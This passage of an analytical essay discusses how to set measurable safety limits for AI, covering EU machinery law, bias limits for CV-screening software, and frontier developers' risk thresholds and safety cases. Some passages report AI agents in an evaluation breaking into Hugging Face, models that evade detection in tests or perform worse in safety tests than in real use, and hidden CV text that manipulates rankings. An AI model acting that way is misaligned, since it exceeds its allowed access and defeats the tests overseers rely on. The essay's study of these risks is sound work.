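Frozen networks can still need an outside assessment, because Part B includes protective devices that detect people. Wolny and colleagues, from Germany's occupational safety institute, a Fraunhofer institute and the federal network agency, apply both laws to such a detector. If no harmonised standard for it exists, a notified body has to assess it, which makes it high-risk under the AI Act. They conclude that the same detector would fall into a lower class once a standard exists. The legal requirements for the detector would then depend on whether a standards committee had finished its work rather than on the danger to workers.

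The 2026 amendments make this conclusion doubtful. Manufacturers of products that remain directly under the AI Act may keep the option of assessing them themselves, even if the products contain high-risk AI, provided they apply harmonised standards that cover all the AI requirements. So a system can be high-risk even if no outside body examines it.

The AI Act's high-risk duties no longer apply directly to machinery. The amendments moved it to a group of sectors whose own laws must incorporate the Act's requirements. The Commission must add these requirements to the Machinery Regulation by 2 August 2028 and ensure a consistent level of protection. Until AI standards for machinery exist, manufacturers can rely on the standards for the AI Act.

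In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, written for the European Trade Union Confederation, Ståhl and Romani (2026) see a two-year gap. Their example is a forklift whose AI brake fails to recognise a colleague stepping out from behind boxes, and which keeps no record of why. The gap is real, but moving machinery to another law didn't cause it. The AI Act's duties for products now also start on 2 August 2028, so the wait would have been just as long if machinery had stayed under that Act. Their other worry, that nobody yet knows how completely the Commission will carry the duties over, is better founded.

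Wolny and colleagues identify two gaps that the amendments don't close. Neither law explains why a product that meets all its requirements is safe, and the Commission's requests for standards don't specify how detailed the standards must be. A standard could therefore repeat "appropriate accuracy" in more words and still satisfy such a request.

They suggest filling both gaps with a safety case, a written argument that leads from test results and other evidence, through intermediate claims, to the claim that the product is safe enough. The car industry already uses safety cases, but Wolny and colleagues know of no detailed published example for AI in machinery, and they concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work. One difficulty is vague wording. If the model is called sufficiently correct because the training data were sufficiently good, neither claim can be checked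 without the other. An assessor can separately test a numerical claim, such as "The detector misses at most 3 in 1,000 people in glare", provided someone has derived that limit from the tolerable risk.

### A qualified applicant who gets no interview

The same derivation can be tried on software that sorts job applications. One protected value is the right not to be discriminated against. Harm occurs when a qualified person gets no interview because of their sex, origin, age or disability. The damage potential ranges from one lost opportunity to long unemployment, and a single model can affect many thousands of people. A protection objective could be that the system must not reject qualified applicants more often because they belong to a protected group.

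The following figures are invented. A company receives 10,000 applications a year for technical jobs:

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 8,000 | 2,000 |
| Qualified applicants | 1,600 | 400 |
| Qualified applicants rejected | 160 (10%) | 80 (20%) |
| Unqualified applicants passed on | 192 (3%) | 48 (3%) |

The system makes 480 errors in 10,000 decisions, so its accuracy is 95.2%. A provider could state this figure in the instructions without revealing that the system rejects qualified women twice as often as qualified men. If it rejected both at the same rate as it now rejects qualified men, it would reject 40 fewer qualified women a year.

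The four-fifths rule, a common rule of thumb in the United States, doesn't reveal the problem either. It treats a selection process as suspicious if one group's success rate is less than 80% of another's. Here the system forwards 20.4% of the men and 18.4% of the women, a ratio of 90%. Even a system that makes no errors can fail this test. If 20% of the men and 30% of the women were qualified and the system forwarded exactly those applicants, the ratio would be 67%. The requirement should therefore limit the miss rates among qualified applicants, because these correspond to the harm.

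To derive a limit, somebody has to decide how much harm is tolerable. Suppose the company accepts that at most 10 qualified women a year lose an interview because the system works less well for women. With *d* for the permitted difference between the two miss rates:

400 × *d* ≤ 10, and therefore *d* ≤ 0.025

This leads to a set of candidate properties:

| Required property | Candidate figure |
|---|---|
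| Share of qualified applicants rejected, in every group | At most 10% |
| Difference between the groups in this share | At most 2.5 percentage points |
| Identical applications with a different name or sex that get a different result | At most 1 in 1,000 |
| Time until a person reviews a rejection after a complaint | At most 5 working days |

Only the second figure follows from the calculation. The others would need their own reasons, such as a comparison with the miss rate of the company's recruiters.

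Testing the second property requires about 780 qualified applicants from each group, at 95% confidence, if both miss rates turn out to be 10%. The company would need two years to collect that many women and almost 40 years to collect that many applicants with a disability that affects 1% of applicants, so the provider has to pool data from many employers. The provider also has to know which group each applicant belongs to. The amended Act lets providers use sensitive data, such as ethnic origin or health, to detect and correct bias if other data is insufficient, and requires them to delete the data afterwards. But the Act can't make applicants disclose a disability to a company that is deciding whether to interview them.

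The third property is easier to test. Both applications in each of 3,000 pairs must get the same result. But this test detects only the direct influence of the name or sex. A system that marks applicants down for career breaks would pass it and still reject many mothers.

Recruiters are the other barrier, but they usually read only the applications that the system passes on, so they can correct its false alarms but not its misses. Suppose they also read the 1,000 rejected applications with the highest scores. If these include half of the wrongly rejected applicants of each sex, and the recruiters recognise 80% of those applicants as wrongly rejected, the miss rate falls from 20% to 12% for women and from 10% to 6% for men. The difference of 6 points is still more than twice the limit. The recruiters may also do worse with women than with men, especially if the model learned from their earlier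 decisions. The second check would then fail where the first one does, as with the two cameras behind the same frosted glass.

### Disputed severity, probability and tolerance

Each of the three quantities behind this calculation is harder to settle than it is for a saw.

A lost interview harms an applicant more if other employers reject her too. If five employers each have a 20% chance of wrongly rejecting a qualified woman and decide independently, all five reject her in about 3 cases in 10,000. If they use the same model and she sends them the same CV, all five may reject her in 2 cases in 10. A provider that grades one rejection as a minor harm overlooks this. The rejection also injures her dignity, whether or not she would have got the job. German equal treatment law recognises both the lost chance and the injury to dignity. It compensates even applicants who would have lost a fair selection,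 but caps their compensation at three months' salary.

The probability of harm is uncertain because nobody reports unfair rejections. A joiner knows when a blade has cut a finger, and the employer has to report it, but rejected applicants seldom learn who got the interview or why. The European Commission gives as one reason for the Act that it may be difficult to find out whether a hiring decision unfairly disadvantaged someone.

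The tolerable level is the most disputed of the three. In the example, the company chose the limit of 10 women a year. If 100 similar employers use the same software, a difference of 2.5 points deprives 1,000 qualified women of an interview each year. To keep the total at 10, the permitted difference would have to be 0.025 points, and a test would need about 7.8 million qualified applicants from each group. The Act doesn't specify whether the limit should apply to each employer or to everyone the software affects.

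Some people would reject the calculation. They can argue that a right belongs to each person, so a company may not offset discrimination against one woman with faster hiring for everyone else. Direct discrimination is unlawful however rarely it happens, whereas the tolerable rate of burst vessels depends on costs and benefits. Providers might also treat a published limit of 2.5 points as permission and see no reason to improve once they reach 2.4 points. Providers also set the limits for the systems they sell. Only biometric systems on the Annex III list can require an outside assessor, so providers of screening software assess themselves.

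But the right to life also belongs to each person, and engineers still set a tolerable rate for fatal accidents. They do so because accidents would otherwise still happen at some rate, which nobody had stated. Similarly, if a company refuses to set a limit on the difference between groups in its screening software's results, there will still be some difference, which nobody has measured. Legislators also accept some remaining risk, even of grave violations. Under the new ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without their consent, a general image generator's safeguards are adequate if they align with the state of the art and prevent such images or "sufficiently reduce" their likelihood.

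The objections are convincing for known, direct discrimination. A rule that no one may deliberately score applicants by origin needs no tolerance, just as the sepsis adviser could have a fixed rule against its four dangerous doses. The objections are less convincing for differences that arise unintentionally from training data. Nobody can guarantee a difference of exactly zero, so a limit is useful as a trigger for investigation and repair, but it shouldn't be a defence. If the provider finds that the system marks applicants down for career breaks, it should correct this even if the overall difference is within 2.5 points.

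### Grading fairness separately from safety

The AI Act puts the whole screening system in one class, although some of its failures would do much more damage than others. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023), an assessment catalogue from a Fraunhofer institute, grades a system separately in six dimensions. For each one, developers begin with a "protection requirements analysis", in which they estimate how much damage would result if the system failed in that dimension and rate the need for protection as low, medium or high. If they rate it low and give reasons, they need do no more work on that dimension. Otherwise they analyse the risks, set objectives and measurable criteria, choose measures and judge whether the result is good enough.

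For the screening system, the first step might look like this:

| Dimension | Possible damage | Need for protection |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness | Whole groups lose access to jobs | High |
| Autonomy and control | Applicants are rejected although no person has looked at their case | High |
| Transparency | Applicants can't challenge a wrong rejection | High |
| Reliability | Qualified people fail because of an unusual CV layout | Medium |
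| Safety and security | No physical injury, but hidden text in a CV could manipulate the ranking | Medium |
| Data protection | Health or family details leak | High |

Others could apply the method and defend different ratings from these. If recruiters read every application anyway, "autonomy and control" might drop to medium. Poretschkin and colleagues contrast the analysis of job applications with a camera that checks car bodies for defects. For that camera, fairness would get a low rating, and developers could concentrate on reliability.

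The high rating for fairness then leads to criteria, such as the limit of 2.5 points, and to measures in four places. The developers can include more qualified women in the data and remove career breaks as an input to the AI component. In the surrounding system, they can have recruiters reread some of the rejections. During operation, they can measure the miss rates every quarter, because the difference may grow when the company advertises new kinds of jobs.

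The catalogue makes it harder to overlook a kind of damage, but "high", like "appropriate", does not specify a number. The rating has the same role as an integrity level but lacks a table of failure rates. Two developers could both rate fairness as high while one permits a difference of 1 point and the other 5 points.

The German standardisation roadmap for AI, first published by the standards bodies DIN and DKE in 2020, also grades systems by possible damage, but it gives each system a single level of criticality. It builds on a five-level pyramid from Germany's Data Ethics Commission. The commission proposed no special rules for the lowest level and, for the levels above it, transparency duties, then approval before use, then continuous supervision, and finally a ban. The roadmap recommends a quick first check so that developers of uncritical systems can continue without extra work. It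 classifies systems as critical if they decide about people or their access to scarce resources, including jobs.

A single level is quick to assign, but as with the AI Act's classes, a developer can't tell from it which change to the system would help most. Suppose the company lets recruiters make the first selection and uses the model only to find additional candidates among those they rejected. If the model then misses someone, nobody loses an interview that the recruiters would have offered. Fairness still matters, because second chances could go mainly to men, but the damage is smaller and a medium rating might be enough. Under the AI Act, the system would remain high-risk because it still evaluates applicants.

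## General-purpose models without a fixed use

The makers of the saw, the aircraft alert and the screening software could begin by stating who would use the system and for what. Developers of general-purpose models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, can't do this because customers use the same model to write letters, check doses, screen applicants and operate other software. If they don't know the use, they don't know who could get hurt, how often, or which other barriers could prevent the harm.

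### The case against assessing a model in general

Nobody can assess the risk of such a model as a whole, Khlaaf (2023) argues in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*. Khlaaf wrote the report for the security company Trail of Bits in March 2023, and it appeared on a preprint server in June 2026. The argument has five steps:

1. Safety means that a system does not harm people, the environment or assets. A system can do exactly what its builders want and still cause harm. Evidence of alignment, as developers call the match between a model's behaviour and human values, is therefore not evidence of safety.
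2. Risk combines the likelihood of a hazard with its severity.
3. The same risk can have different causes and consequences in different applications.
4. Developers can't infer a trained model's behaviour from its design, because the design determines how the model learns but not what it learns.
5. A general-purpose model has so many applications that assessing its risk and safety as a whole is "intractable".

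Khlaaf concludes that assessors should examine each intended use separately, within a written operational design domain, as car makers do. The stronger conclusion, that nobody can call a model safe in general, also requires the premise that a system should be called safe only after someone has compared its risk with a tolerable level. Guide 51 supports this premise by defining safety as freedom from intolerable risk.

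The harm caused by a model's errors depends on how the model is used. Suppose a model gives the wrong dose in 1 of 100 answers about drugs. This does no harm to a novelist who needs a detail for a plot. But hospital staff who ask for a new dose for each of 20 patients every four hours get about one wrong answer a day. Khlaaf's example of a safety requirement also depends on a known use. An automated car must not cross a lane boundary if this would make another road user brake, accelerate or corner at more than 2 metres per second squared. Engineers can choose this limit because they know that the car shares the road with other vehicles. They have no comparable information for a model that "answers questions".

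The fifth step is weaker. It shows that nobody can list and assess every use, but some statements about a model can be justified without such a list. For example, if a model can't write working attack software at all, nobody can use it for that purpose.

Khlaaf also points out that aviation authorities certify particular aircraft designs, not vehicles in general. But they also certify engines separately, before the engine maker knows every aircraft that will use them. The engine's certificate states operating limits, and the aircraft maker has to show that the whole aircraft is safe within those limits. Model developers could publish similar limits, such as error rates for certain kinds of question, without claiming that the model is safe.

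### Severity when the output is text

Khlaaf proposes five categories for describing an operational design domain for AI: the application, the people involved, the part of the system through which harm arises, protected characteristics such as race or disability, and assets. Assessors check the combinations for hazards. One example is a skin cancer classifier that misses cancers on dark skin because its training data contained too few patients with dark skin.

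The lists contain 17 fields of application, 8 kinds of people and 19 protected characteristics, which make 2,584 combinations from these three lists alone. Fixing the field of application leaves 152, which a team can work through. But the field "human health" includes both explaining a leaflet and recommending a dose for sepsis, so assessors need a much narrower use than the list provides to judge how severe an error would be.

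For that judgement, Khlaaf uses four severity categories adapted from MIL-STD-882E:

| Category | Harm to people | Harm to assets and the environment |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Death, permanent total disability or "direct harm" | Significant loss, or irreversible and significant environmental damage |
| Critical | Incitement, manipulation, radicalisation or discrimination that may cause mental or physical harm, or serious errors that affect many people | Considerable loss, or significant but reversible environmental damage |
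| Major | Injury, or serious errors that affect a few people | Moderate loss, or reversible environmental damage |
| Minor | Injury or errors without lasting harm | Negligible loss, or minimal environmental damage |

The main addition for language models is in the critical category, which covers text that leads people to harm themselves or others. The scale is still coarse, because one death and 10,000 deaths both count as catastrophic, as does "direct harm", which could include injuries as minor as a bruise.

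The likelihoods are less clear than the severities. Khlaaf rates biased text from a language model as a critical hazard that occurs "occasionally", with a probability between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10, but doesn't say what period or number of answers this covers. If the probability applies to each answer, a service that gives a million answers a day produces at least 1,000 biased ones daily, whereas if it applies to the model's whole lifetime, biased text will probably never appear. Khlaaf leaves estimating likelihood to later research, because nobody has worked out how to determine failure probabilities for AI. Specifying a model's use therefore helps assessors judge severity, but doesn't give them the failure rate they need to calculate risk.

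### Starting from the damage alone

Instead, developers of the most capable models mostly start by choosing a level of damage that would be unacceptable in any use, then ask which capabilities a model would need to cause it.

OpenAI has published two such levels. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. The company announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting this document. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets a lower level, which includes risks that a model will contribute materially to "greater than 50 fatalities or $1 billion of property damages or losses" from a single incident.

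OpenAI (2026) published the second document in May to explain how its practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. OpenAI uses one definition to cover both the "catastrophic" risks in California's law and the "systemic" risks in the EU's rules. An incident that killed 500 people would meet the threshold of 50 deaths but not the threshold of thousands. OpenAI justifies the higher threshold by saying that the most severe risks should get attention in proportion to their size, and it deals with many lesser harms by other means.

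California's law, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act are not independent support for this approach. Developers' frameworks served as a foundation for all three, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI.

Both definitions work poorly for harm that adds up slowly. Suppose a model's dosing advice kills one patient in each of 500 hospitals over a year. The total is below "thousands", and the deaths count as 500 separate incidents unless a regulator treats them as one because they share a model. Preventing such harm is left to the hospitals and the vendor of the dosing tool, who know how the model is used and can derive requirements from that use.

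OpenAI closely tracks a risk only if it meets four further criteria. Someone must be able to describe how the harm would come about, tests must be able to measure the capability behind it, the harm must have been impossible with the tools of 2021, and it must be immediate or irreparable. The measurability criterion is questionable, because a harm is no less severe when nobody has a test for it. OpenAI therefore keeps a second list of capabilities that need more research, such as a model's ability to perform worse in safety tests than in real use. Persuasion is on neither list. The governance framework includes "harmful manipulation", but OpenAI calls its approach there exploratory and relies mainly on monitoring after release.

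### From thousands of deaths to a safeguard

For each tracked risk, OpenAI sets capability thresholds called "High" and "Critical". A model at the High threshold needs safeguards before release, and one at the Critical threshold needs them even during development. For cyberattacks, the route from severe harm to the Critical safeguard looks like this:

| Step | What OpenAI specifies | What remains a judgement |
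|---|---|---|
| Severe harm | Thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars lost | Why these figures |
| Path to the harm | One person or group uses the model to hack military or industrial systems, for example | Whether such an attack would do that much damage |
| Critical threshold | The model finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or invents and carries out new kinds of attack when given only a goal | How many systems are "many", and how well protected they must be |
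| Test | Automated tests with scores set in advance, and deeper studies by experts where needed | Whether all the evidence together shows that the model has crossed the threshold |
| Required safeguard | Development stops until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security controls for this level | What those safeguards should be |
| Acceptance | The safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | What is sufficient |

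Only the severe harm is quantified. In the vessel example, the permitted failure rate of the valve was calculated from the tolerable number of deaths. Here, no calculation connects thousands of deaths to the capability threshold, or the threshold to the strength of the safeguards. A critic in the forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* called the standard for High safeguards "super vague" and found it very unclear how much assurance would be enough.

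The thresholds still have practical consequences. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported that the company's upcoming model Astra might have reached the Critical level. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed this and announced stronger safeguards. Astra was the first model the company placed at this level. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had by then paused about two weeks of training for release and put its largest training run on hold.

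OpenAI's new monitoring, which adds about 20% to the computing power needed, is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity. Whether that is fast enough depends on the attack. An alert after 30 minutes leaves people two and a half hours to stop an attack that takes three hours to do damage, but comes twenty minutes too late for one that takes ten minutes. To derive the alert time from the protection objective, OpenAI would need to estimate how long the fastest attack that could do severe harm would take, and allow for the time people need to respond.

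OpenAI also lists isolation as a possible safeguard, meaning that a model can't do harm because it has no access to the outside. In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. This is evidence that developers must demonstrate isolation before they count it as a safeguard.

### Tests that cannot show absence

Deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold is harder than measuring a miss rate. A test can show that a model has a dangerous capability, but a test that finds none may only show that the testers didn't use the right tools or instructions. OpenAI therefore treats a one-time test result as a lower bound on what the model can do. It has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold when it couldn't rule this out. This is a sensible default, similar to the worst-case assumptions in STPA, but it means that developers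 apply strict safeguards to some models that don't need them.

The problem is worst for loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct or shut down a model. In OpenAI's three-tier scale for this risk, a model at tier 2 can reliably evade detection across a variety of test methods. If the tests find nothing, the model may be harmless, or it may have reached tier 2. More tests of the same kind can't distinguish these cases, so developers need other evidence, such as evidence that restrictions on the model would hold even if it tried to get around them.

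Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, describes similar difficulties in the history of its safety policy. In February 2026, it concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". To avoid relying on those assessments alone, it also published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model.

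An earlier version of the policy had also contained a numerical safety margin, a sixfold "scaling buffer" between tested models and dangerous ones. Such a number is useful only if someone can check whether a model meets it, but in 2024 Anthropic reported that it had not designed some of its tests to establish this margin and that its techniques couldn't predict such margins with confidence. It relied on observation and rough predictions instead.

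### A probability that nobody has accepted

Railway and aviation rules set a permitted rate for each grade of severity, such as the tolerable hazard rate of the freight train. OpenAI says it estimates both the severity and the probability of harm from cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It accepts a model if the remaining risk is within "acceptable levels", but doesn't attach a probability to those levels. Since February 2026, Anthropic has promised to publish reports that quantify the risk of all its released models. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* recommends safeguards for the whole industry that would keep catastrophic risks "reliably low". Even with a well-founded estimate, nobody can judge whether a risk is low enough until someone sets a limit.

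The following invented figures show what a limit could achieve. Suppose a regulator allows each model to contribute to one catastrophe in 10,000 years. Ten groups a year seriously try to misuse the model, and one in 100 of them would succeed if the safeguards failed. With *p* for the probability that the safeguards fail:

10 per year × 0.01 × *p* ≤ 0.0001 per year, and therefore *p* ≤ 0.001

If attempts were independent, developers could confirm this with 95% confidence by testing about 3,000 attempts without a failure. But once someone publishes a way round the safeguards, everyone can use it until the developer closes the gap. If such a gap is open for one week in a year and attempts are spread evenly, *p* is about 0.02, almost 20 times the limit. To meet the limit, the developer must keep the total time that gaps are open to about nine hours a year, even if the safeguards never fail at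 any other time. In practice, the total time would have to be shorter, because attackers will make more attempts while a gap is open.

This gives engineers a required property to work towards, but all three inputs are guesses. The FAA could take its limits from accident records, but nobody has such records for catastrophes caused by AI. The limit would also have to cover all developers together. If ten models each contribute to one catastrophe every 10,000 years, society should expect one every 1,000 years. No authority has divided a total limit among AI developers, as the FAA did among the failure conditions of an aircraft.

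In the vessel example, the operator and the regulator agreed on the tolerable risk. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends whether safeguards are sufficient, company leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the decisions. The people who could be harmed have no part in this process, and the company that accepts the risk also profits from the release. Providers of most high-risk systems under the AI Act also assess themselves, but the possible damage from general-purpose models is far greater.

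Outside reviewers could partly correct this. Anthropic says that since April 2026 its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, may request external reviews of the risk reports and must approve the reviewers. The reviewers can question the company's estimates, but without a stated limit they have nothing definite to compare those estimates with.

Competition can also weaken the requirement. If another developer releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own safeguards. It must rigorously confirm the release, find that the�change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce it, and still protect better than the other developer. This is defensible in part because blocking a capability that anyone can get elsewhere prevents little harm. But railway rules allow comparison only with a proven system that would still be approved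 today, while OpenAI's clause allows comparison with a system that OpenAI's own rules would not permit. If several developers use the same clause, each can justify lowering its safeguards by pointing to another.

### What a safety case can add

One reply to Khlaaf is that developers can argue for a model's safety without assessing every use. They can write a safety case, a structured argument from evidence to a claim. Wolny and colleagues recommended safety cases for machinery. In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) reviewed how developers construct them for AI and found that traditional safety cases assume a precise specification, known failure modes and a fixed design. With general-purpose models, however, developers discover capabilities only after training, testers often have no correct answers to compare results with, and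 a provider may update a model without asking its users.

An inability argument is the argument that a model can't perform a certain harmful task, supported by tests in which skilled people tried to make it do so. It doesn't require a list of every possible use of the model. This is the best answer to the fifth step of Khlaaf's argument, but it covers only the named task, and the tests can't prove the model lacks the ability. It also stops working as models improve. OpenAI can no longer use it for Astra and cyberattacks, and has to argue instead that its safeguards work.

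OpenAI lists several possible claims that developers can make about a model's safety. Against malicious users, they can claim that the model withstands attempts to get harmful help, that monitoring catches those who succeed, or that only trustworthy people have access. Against a model that causes harm by itself, they can claim, among other things, that it consistently applies human values. Khlaaf would not accept this last claim as evidence of safety, because a well-intentioned system can also do harm. The objection is right about the system as a whole, but developers can still use evidence of alignment to argue that a model won't cause harm by pursuing goals nobody gave it. Such evidence helps much less if a user hides a harmful purpose behind harmless requests.

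Where there are no correct answers, developers often argue that the model is no worse than what people use now. Lee and colleagues point out that existing systems may never have been formally certified. Using them as the standard then permits whatever faults they have, as with the doctors who gave no vasopressor to half of the patients with very low blood pressure.

Safety cases also don't supply the missing limit on acceptable risk. Lee and colleagues expect them to help people define it, because a developer has to write down the claim, the evidence and the baseline. This makes gaps easier to find. But if the top claim is that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, the supporting argument can't establish what "sufficiently" means.

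The organisation that deploys a general-purpose model can often fix its use and then derive safety requirements for that use. Lee and colleagues apply their approach to a system that evaluates tenders for a government. Its operators know that errors could harm bidders, who may lose a contract unfairly, and taxpayers, who may pay too much. They can therefore derive limits on wrong rejections, as the employer did for job applications.

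If the system runs on another company's model, an update to that model can invalidate the operators' test results. Suppose the operators need 3,000 tenders to confirm a limit of 1 wrong rejection in 1,000, and receive 500 a year. Collecting that many new tenders would take six years, and by then the provider will have replaced the model several times. The operators therefore need to test each new version on old tenders that were not in its training data, and the contract should require the provider to keep the previously tested version running until those tests are finished.
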